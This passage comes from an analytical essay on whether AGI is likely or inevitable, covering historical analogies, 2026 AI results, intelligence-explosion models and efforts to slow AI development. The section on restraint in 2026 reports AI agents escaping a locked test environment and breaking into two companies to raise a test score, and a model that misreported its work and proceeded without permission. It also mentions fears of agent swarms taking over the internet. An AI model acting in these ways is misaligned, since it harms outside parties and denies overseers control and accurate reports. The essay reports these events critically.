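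Real inventions differ from these apples in ways that favour AGI. People know what they are trying to invent, so they give more attention to valuable inventions, and they can try again in later decades if they fail. But some inventions may be too difficult for anyone, and these would not appear in a count of multiple inventions, however large. Critics think AGI is one of them, and the fact that different people often make the same easier inventions independently does not show that the critics are wrong.

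Thousands of capable people can miss a discovery for decades, even when it is well within human ability and some of them are looking for it. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians, politically isolated from each other during the Cold War, developed different fields. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

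### Competition as the mechanism

A pattern in past inventions is a better basis for prediction if we know the reason for it. Allan Dafoe, who now leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed competition as a reason in a 2015 article on technological determinism. A society can ignore a new technology for a time, but if a rival adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the society has to follow or lose its resources to the rival. Historians who study inventions closely tend to find people making choices, while those who study whole centuries tend to find trends that no one seems to control, and Dafoe thinks both can be right for this reason. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that technology only opens a door, but "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

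His main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for about two centuries Japan largely did without them. Historians disagree about how fully Japan gave up guns, since many villagers kept them for hunting and protecting crops. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and modern cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years Japan had a revolution, and its new rulers set out to industrialise as fast as they could.

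Dafoe also suggests that the timing of an AI breakthrough might depend on when computing becomes fast and cheap enough. Researchers had the main ideas behind neural networks long before computers were fast enough to make them very useful. If they had missed those ideas, they would probably have found them before long, because computing eventually becomes so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment with it. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

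Competition explains the spread of a technology better than its first appearance. Perry could use his ships to pressure Japan only because somebody had already built them. Rivalry can also drive a first attempt if a government expects its enemy to make one. The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. Such fear keeps people trying, which is the third factor in the product, but it doesn't make a solution easier to find. Rivalry would not have produced a bomb if uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

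The mechanism also depends on rivals being free to build the technology. Japan could hold out for two centuries because it was an island and nobody strong enough had tried to force it open. If every power capable of building a technology agreed not to, and could check that the others were complying, competition would no longer push them to build it. Barnett and colleagues think humans are incapable of such restraint when the advantage is large enough. Their critics reply that people's ability to coordinate can change too.

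### Flight, fusion and molecular assemblers

People who cite the brain as an existence proof often compare AGI to flight, which birds showed was possible before people achieved it. But engineers succeeded at flight, and a fair comparison has to include other things that nature had shown to be possible, whether or not engineers built them.

| Example in nature | When people had a definite idea of the technology | First working device | Lag |
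|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that take nitrogen from the air and make it usable by plants | 1886, Hermann Hellriegel's experiments | 1909, Fritz Haber's ammonia process | 23 years |
| Birds | 1799, George Cayley's design for a fixed-wing aircraft | 1903, the Wright brothers' aeroplane | 104 years |
| The Sun | 1920, Arthur Eddington's proposal that fusion powers the stars | No power station yet | 106 years so far |
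| Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells | 1959, Richard Feynman's talk about arranging atoms one by one | No general assembler yet | 67 years so far |

The starting dates are debatable. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years before Cayley, and counting from then would make the lag much longer. If we count work on AGI from Alan Turing's 1950 article on whether machines can think, it has lasted 76 years. That is less time than flight took after Cayley began, so the wait is not yet a strong reason for doubt.

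Flight fits the determinist account well. Cayley understood that fixed wings could hold an aircraft up while something else pushed it forward, but no engine of his time was light enough. By 1903 engineers had developed petrol engines for other purposes, and the Wright brothers could build one of about 12 horsepower. Several people were close to success once light engines existed. Samuel Langley's rival machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew.

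Fusion does not fit so well. The United States released fusion energy in a bomb in 1952, but more than 70 years of research on controlled fusion have not yet produced a power station. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fuel pellet that had received 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid. The company Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. It may succeed, but fusion shows that engineers can know the physics of a useful device and still spend decades trying to build it.

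The Sun is also less of an existence proof for fusion reactors than it seems. Its gravity holds its fuel together, and each cubic metre of its core produces only a few hundred watts, about as much as a compost heap. A fusion reactor has to hold its fuel in some other way and produce far more power per cubic metre. The brain is a much better model for engineers in this respect, since it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts.

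Molecular assemblers are a different case, because the natural example does only part of what people want. A ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions. Drexler argued that engineers could extend this principle to machines that build a vast range of objects with atomic precision. The chemist Richard Smalley replied that such machines could not control chemical reactions well enough, and that the limited chemistry of ribosomes is no reason to think they could. Bostrom notes that considerable theoretical work had not led to agreement about whether the technology is feasible. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester made a small molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, but it is far from a general assembler. The human brain is likewise only a partial example of AGI if the definition requires more than any human brain has ever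 done.

Nitrogen fixation shows that engineers don't have to copy nature's method. Haber's process needs high pressure and a temperature of several hundred degrees, while bacteria fix nitrogen in ordinary soil. Industry still has no comparable process that works under mild conditions. This supports Rapaport's point that AGI would not have to work like a brain.

Engineers succeeded in two of these four cases, but a different choice of cases could easily give a different success rate, so the reasons for success are more informative. It helps if nature's example works at a scale that engineers can reproduce, and if other industries develop the missing parts for their own purposes. AGI does well on both counts, because the brain is small and computing power has grown cheaper for reasons that often had nothing to do with AI. It also helps to know what is missing, and here AGI does less well. Cayley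 knew that he needed a light engine, while AI researchers disagree about what, if anything, they still need.

### Technologies people have held back

People can also know how to build something and decide not to. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists examples of what her research group, AI Impacts, calls resisted technological temptations. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although these infections kill about half a million people a year. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they agreed on safety rules. No country has tried to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere, although this would probably be cheap compared with the damage from warming.

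The recombinant DNA pause lasted about a year, and the barrier to strep vaccines about a generation. Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the same basic method. Many countries prohibit cloning people, and 30 years after Dolly no one has been confirmed to have done it. Fear of the law is one reason. Cloning a person would also have been dangerous for the mothers and children, since Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few people wanted to do it.

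Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning seems to be a genuine counterexample, but they think it says little about AI. A cloned genius would take decades to grow up, so a country that allowed cloning would not benefit for a long time, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They explain the restrictions on nuclear power by its substitutes, because a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. They treat nuclear weapons as the real test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

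These replies are reasonable individually, but Drago objects that together they make the theory impossible to refute, because determinists judge whether a technology's advantage was decisive by whether people built it. Rating each technology's advantage, speed and substitutes before looking at what happened to it would avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have done so for a large sample. By that standard, geoengineering is a difficult case for determinists, since its effects would be fast and nothing else could cool the planet as quickly. But it would not give one country an overwhelming lead over the others, so it does not contradict the narrow version of their claim.

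The record of nuclear weapons is also more mixed than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Several governments that could have built them chose not to, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Limiting a weapon to nine countries may greatly reduce the danger of war, but one country building it is enough to show that somebody will. Similarly, in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad consensus among scientists that it was too early to try.

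The failed bans are also limited as evidence because printing presses, industrial machines and encryption software all existed before governments tried to restrict them. Smugglers could take a working design, and buyers already knew its value. If governments tried to prevent a first AGI, there would be no finished design to steal, but the restrictions might have to cover many ordinary improvements in AI, each profitable and none obviously the last step. History has few examples of anyone trying to do this, and current attempts to restrain AI are too recent to show whether it can work.

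Drago's examples mostly show that people can speed technologies up. Governments subsidised solar and wind power before either could compete with coal, and the American government went to the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. He argues that AI also depended on choices that were not obviously profitable, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If so, AGI's date depends on what people decide. But someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can accept all of this, because people may be able to bring a technology forward by decades without being able to prevent it.

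Drago also asks why anyone who thought full automation inevitable would need to found a company to bring it about. This objection has limited force, because Barnett and colleagues say they want to hasten automation, and the timing of an inevitable event can matter a great deal. Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Mechanize's founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago co-founded a company that develops AI to help people compete with automation.

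Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, criticises the essay but accepts a good deal of determinism. Keller points out that some water stays in mountain lakes instead of running down to the deepest valley, and some glacier ice has been frozen for over a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology, despite every incentive to adopt it. Keller also argues that the route matters even when the destination is fixed. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but independence came peacefully to Canada and Australia, while in India it displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The comparison with the Amish is limited, because their restraint does not stop anyone else from building anything. But if a society can delay a change for decades, forecasts based on economic pressure need wide error bars.

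### Choosing a reference class for AGI

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often similar things happen. Barnett and colleagues put AGI in the same class as nuclear weapons because they expect it to bring quick and overwhelming advantages. Grace thinks the cases of restraint are relevant too, partly because a technology that could kill its makers is not really an advantage to them. Someone who agrees with Deutsch that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough would compare it to problems that could not be solved until someone had a new idea.

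Each choice reflects a real similarity, and there is no neutral way to rank them. A large class, such as all important inventions since 1800, provides plenty of cases, but most have little in common with AGI, and the class includes only technologies that people built. A narrow class can match AGI more closely but has few cases, if any. The table of natural examples has four, and the class of inventions that could do most human cognitive work has none, unless AGI has already arrived.

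The choice matters less if each past case is used only as evidence about the factor it bears on. Fusion and molecular assemblers are evidence about how easily solutions are found, because people have wanted them for a long time and nobody has forbidden them. Cloning and nuclear weapons are evidence about whether effort continues, because people already knew roughly how to make them when the main attempts to restrict them began. Cases of several people independently inventing the same thing are evidence that effort would continue without any one inventor or company.

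Treating the factors separately also makes disagreements easier to locate. Suppose two forecasters read the history of restraint the same way and agree there is a 90% chance that work on AGI will continue as long as necessary. One compares the technical problem to powered flight and puts findability at 90%, while the other compares it to molecular assemblers and puts it at 30%. Their estimates of the chance that AGI will eventually arrive are then 81% and 27%. The whole difference comes from findability, and a longer list of successful inventions would do little to resolve it.

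## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Existing AI systems are better evidence about whether people can find AGI than the history of other inventions is. A theorem about neural networks does not settle the question, because it is true whether or not anyone can find AGI. Engineers found today's working systems, however, by searching with a realistic amount of time, data and computation. If the method behind these systems keeps improving, each new system also tests whether the method has reached its limit.

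Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change an estimate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AGI is findable at 30% and another at 90%. Suppose also that this year's AI results were three times as likely if AGI is findable as if it is not. The rule multiplies each forecaster's odds by three, so 30% becomes 56% and 90% becomes 96%. The universal approximation theorem has a multiplier of one, so it changes neither estimate.

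Whether three is a reasonable multiplier depends on the results. An improvement counts in favour of findability only to the extent that a sceptic would not have expected it. Deutsch, for example, compares AI systems to skyscrapers that will never fly, so he would expect them to improve every year without becoming AGI.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much money, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Most of the algorithmic gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This makes continued progress more likely, because a steady supply of small improvements is less likely to stop suddenly. But Genewein and colleagues accept that current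 methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

### Four results and what each one tests

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds that become infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that plan and work on their own) found the proof in 88 hours, which is roughly a century of work for a single agent. The result tests whether AI systems can solve a hard unsolved problem.

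A company can choose which successes to announce, so one famous proof is weak evidence of how often its systems succeed. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October are better evidence, and they also test how widely the ability extends within mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

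ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can handle unfamiliar situations. It consists of hundreds of small turn-based games made by human designers. A player is not told the rules or goals and has to work out both by exploring. When the test came out in March 2026, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI systems. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September.

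| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Leading systems at launch | 0.26% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the interface |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the lower figure for a plain interface, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and the higher one for an interface that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With the second interface, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, so this result surprised informed sceptics and deserves a larger multiplier than another high score on a familiar exam.

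The fourth result concerns AI research itself. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures, and its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. This tests whether AI systems can contribute to the search for AGI. If they can, the hazard rate may rise over time, even as the remaining problems get harder.

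Chan and colleagues also cite measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. That length at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, which is roughly 16-fold growth a year. The computation used in the largest training runs grew only about fourfold a year over the last decade. This comparison fits poorly with van Rooij and colleagues' prediction that the resources needed to handle more complex situations must explode.

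### What is wrong with the benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence because the tests are faulty. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from public software projects. Companies commonly reported scores on a vetted subset, SWE-bench Verified, on which the best models scored near 80%.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which is a sign that test answers had got into the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

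Contamination makes a model look better than it is, while a test that rejects correct solutions makes it look worse. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so if nobody could fairly pass the 82 flawed ones, the highest fair score would be about 84%. Together, these two problems had made the benchmark useless for comparing the best models.

Landgrebe and Smith put more weight on SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% when the test came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder problems, which accounts for some of the difference. The scores are also from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

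The rest of their evidence shows several ways a score can mislead. When researchers hid some of the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, some models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. AI models that grade other models' answers tend to give higher scores to long answers with authoritative citations and neat formatting. This bias could affect Anthropic's 26% estimate, which uses ratings from the company's own models.

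Landgrebe and Smith explain these failures by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. They say that bad tests weaken the case that AI systems have general intelligence, but don't show that the systems lack it or that AGI is impossible.

They also predict that AI systems will fail tests that developers cannot see in advance and that the test makers keep replacing. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being such a test, because systems are scored on games that ARC Prize does not publish. One model's results illustrate their concern. In October 2026, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its scores on the older tests were a poor guide to its ability to handle new situations.

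But leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on the third test by November. Developers may have trained them on many similar games, so the scores may overstate how well they handle new kinds of task. Even so, the models had to work out the rules of games they had not seen. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike human life. ARC Prize agrees that the test does not capture the complexity of the real world. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction therefore looks wrong for small, orderly environments and remains open for messier ones.

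### Contamination and open problems

Contamination in the usual sense cannot explain a model's proof of an open problem, because a model cannot memorise a solution that nobody has found. If a program such as Lean has checked the proof, a persuasive style cannot explain its acceptance either, because Lean accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones by the rules of logic. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but that is much easier than checking the whole proof. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with proof code for such a check.

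A problem may be listed as open after it has been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, replied that he had listed them as open only because he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. This literature search was useful, but it did not produce new solutions. The same mistake is unlikely for a Millennium Prize problem, since many specialists would have recognised a published solution.

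Unpublished work is harder to rule out as a source. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unfinished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did not come up with the main idea, but they still turned it into a complete proof. They could not have memorised that proof, because it did not exist before. The dispute also concerns only one result, while the October manuscripts cover hundreds of problems.

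The models learned mathematical techniques from their training data, as mathematicians learn them from books and teachers. Most new mathematics can be described as a recombination of known techniques, which is how a sceptic might describe the models' proofs. If AGI needs no completely new idea, research of this kind could bring it much closer.

Landgrebe and Smith can accept all of these proofs without giving up their main thesis, which concerns complex systems such as people and societies. Mathematics is about as far from a complex system as a subject can be. It also gives unusually good feedback, because a computer can check an answer without human help. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that current methods can find new solutions where answers are easy to check, but weaker evidence about work such as running a school or negotiating a treaty, where it may take years to learn whether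 a decision was good and nobody can go back and try a different one to compare.

### From automated research to superhuman AI

If results in AI research are also easy to check, AI systems could help find whatever is still missing. Chan and colleagues argue that this could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes years of progress in months or less. AI systems would do more of the research and help produce better systems, which would then do even more. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because developers can use an improved program almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years.

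One estimate puts the number of artificial researchers that OpenAI's computers could run at 20 million, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. It divides the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the computers can generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number a model uses for a day's worth of research, about 5 × 10^5. It assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than current systems.

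More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest ideas run out. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, t is time, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software amounts to more researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

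Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The result is sensitive to r. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends well below 1. With r at 0.73 and the same β, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, so the explosion would not last. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing power grew rapidly in the period behind these estimates, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the estimates of r too high. The equation also cannot hold for long, because with the average figures it implies an infinite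 number of doublings within 19 months.

Chan and colleagues discuss other possible obstacles. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and small experiments may not show what works in large systems. Text from the internet may soon be too scarce to sustain even the current pace of progress. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. The evidence on most of these obstacles is mixed or indirect, and Chan and colleagues conclude only that automation could trigger an explosion.

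The equation describes what happens after AI can do all AI research, so it cannot show that AI will get that far. This limitation matters more for whether the possibility of AGI makes it likely. The evidence that AI will get that far is the trend in what AI systems can do, which Chan and colleagues tentatively extend to projects lasting months by mid-2028. They also report that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. A few such gaps could slow the whole process if people had to do that work at human speed.

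### "They would have done so already"

In November, the philosophers and computer scientists Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) replied to Chan and colleagues in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, and called the expectation of AGI in the near future "baseless". They overstate Chan and colleagues' tentative extrapolation as a prediction that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, but their main criticism does not depend on this. They argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI because nobody knows how to build it, and that anyone who did would have built it already.

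This is unconvincing because people don't always carry out a plan as soon as they have one. By early 1945, American physicists knew how to make a uranium bomb that fires one piece of uranium into another. They were so confident in the design that they never tested a complete bomb before using one that August, but they had to wait for factories to produce enough enriched uranium. Similarly, a company could know how to build AGI and still need years to build the data centres.

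A weaker version of the argument is reasonable. The rewards for building AGI would be enormous, so if well-funded companies kept failing for many years, that would be good evidence that none of them knew how. Altman claimed in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. If the company still hadn't built it by late 2026, that is only weak evidence against his claim, because less than two years had passed.

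The argument is also too weak, even if nobody knows how to build AGI now. Someone in 1902 could have said correctly that nobody knew how to build a working aeroplane, but the Wright brothers flew one the next year. A solution is findable if a search for it can succeed, even if none has yet. So Chan and colleagues don't need a roadmap to argue that AGI is likely, though they would need something close to one to argue that it is certain.

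Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people can't. One answer is that the machines don't have to be more intelligent than their designers at first. Millions of systems at the level of a good researcher could try far more ideas than a few thousand people can. Search can also find things its designers couldn't, as when AI systems prove theorems that the people who trained them could not.

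Their point about bottlenecks is stronger. AGI may depend on a breakthrough in cognitive science that nobody has made, and such an obstacle would be hard to see in a trend until progress stopped. Deutsch's missing philosophical idea would be a bottleneck of this kind. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks as an obstacle, but they have no data on whether coming up with a fundamentally new idea is one of those tasks.

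But Hattiangadi and colleagues go from calling imminent AGI "highly uncertain" to calling it pure speculation, and conclude that any estimate of the chance of an AGI catastrophe should be tiny. Uncertainty about whether a bottleneck exists does not justify a tiny probability, because it leaves open the possibility that there is none. They also write that there is no evidence that AI systems could work out how to achieve AGI. However, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, and in certain cases they predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. This is some evidence, and although it may not be strong, it makes a chance close to zero hard to defend.

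### Who says that AGI is already here

Some people think engineers have already found AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not officially call the model AGI. Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that she based this on Claude's programming ability, which she compared to that of Anthropic's best engineers.

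The most careful argument, which came before Astra, is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). It starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. A system doesn't need to be perfect or expert in every field to qualify, since no person is, and it doesn't need to work like a human brain. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues think AI should be judged the same way.

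Chen and colleagues set out three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in Turing's test, where people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is already more than anyone asks of a person.

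In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces its answers. This is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. It is less relevant to predictions about AGI, because a machine that does the work of a scientist will affect the world in the same way whether or not it counts as intelligent.

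Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They begin with almost all human cognitive tasks, but answer critics who mention tasks that need a body by saying that requiring one would be biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two terms raise different expectations. An ordinary person has general intelligence, but people who predict that AGI will transform the economy usually mean something that can replace experts in most fields.

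Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets an even lower threshold. In Musser's account, he thinks AGI arrived with language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if it does many of them badly. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in 2023. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability, so an early chatbot was general even though it was not very capable.

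Others apply stricter definitions and reach the opposite conclusion. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet, and would learn better than people do from much less. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer of the field, uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark.

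In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the economic definition in OpenAI's charter to mean that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. He judged that AI had clearly not met this standard, but he was writing about GPT-5.4, which preceded Astra. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with especially poor results for storing new long-term memories. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists 23 requirements and argues that larger models alone cannot meet them all, so success on any single benchmark proves little.

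By Chen and colleagues' definition, AGI already exists, and predictions that it would never be built were wrong. Anyone who accepts that definition no longer needs to argue that AGI is likely because it is possible. But forecasters still have to estimate the probability of AGI in the stronger, economic sense, factor by factor.

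## Attempts to slow, stop or speed up AGI development

The third factor in the product is whether people will keep trying to build AGI, and the best evidence about this is what developers and governments do. In 2026, companies and legislators proposed several possible examples of what Chalmers calls defeaters, though most would only slow AGI development.

A measure can delay AGI, prevent it, or change what kind of AGI people build. If the hazard rate is a steady 5% a year from the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is about 51%. A complete two-year halt, followed by a return to the old rate, lowers that chance to 46%. Permanent restrictions that halve the rate lower it to 30%. In both cases the chance still approaches 100% in the long run. To prevent AGI, a measure must bring the rate to zero, or make it fall towards zero quickly enough. A rule about what kind of AGI people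 may build, such as a requirement that people can always switch it off, might not change any of these figures.

A delay can help prevent AGI if people use the time to agree on a lasting ban. But a halt can delay AGI by less time than the halt lasts, because chips may keep improving in the meantime and let researchers catch up quickly afterwards.

### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI held back twice. On 21 July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

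In September OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would push ahead with a task without asking permission.

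OpenAI's decision to reject GPT-6.1 delayed a product only briefly. The company turned to future models that it expected to be even more capable, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 before rejecting it, so if that model had been AGI, the company would have kept AGI from the public, but AGI would already have existed. The July pause is more relevant to prevention because it interrupted training, but it was temporary.

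A rule about training would have a wider effect than a decision about one release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company dropped GPT-6.1, proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer that could not write a convincing document would have to stop, so the effect on AGI depends on how hard the standard is to meet.

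In July more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. The Decoder points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

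Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His first reason was that AI systems had started to help build their successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

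His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is about as long as the two-year halt in the example above.

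Amodei had been more pessimistic in January, when *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". By November he had changed his mind about slowing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His change of mind within a year is a reason not to treat an expert's view of what is politically possible, including his November view, as a fixed fact.

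The main proposal for prevention is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) criticises the bill as far too broad. If that criticism is right, the bill would certainly cover AGI. But Congress has not passed it, and President Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, and a later Congress could repeal it. The bill therefore shows that some legislators want prevention, but it is weak evidence that they will achieve it.

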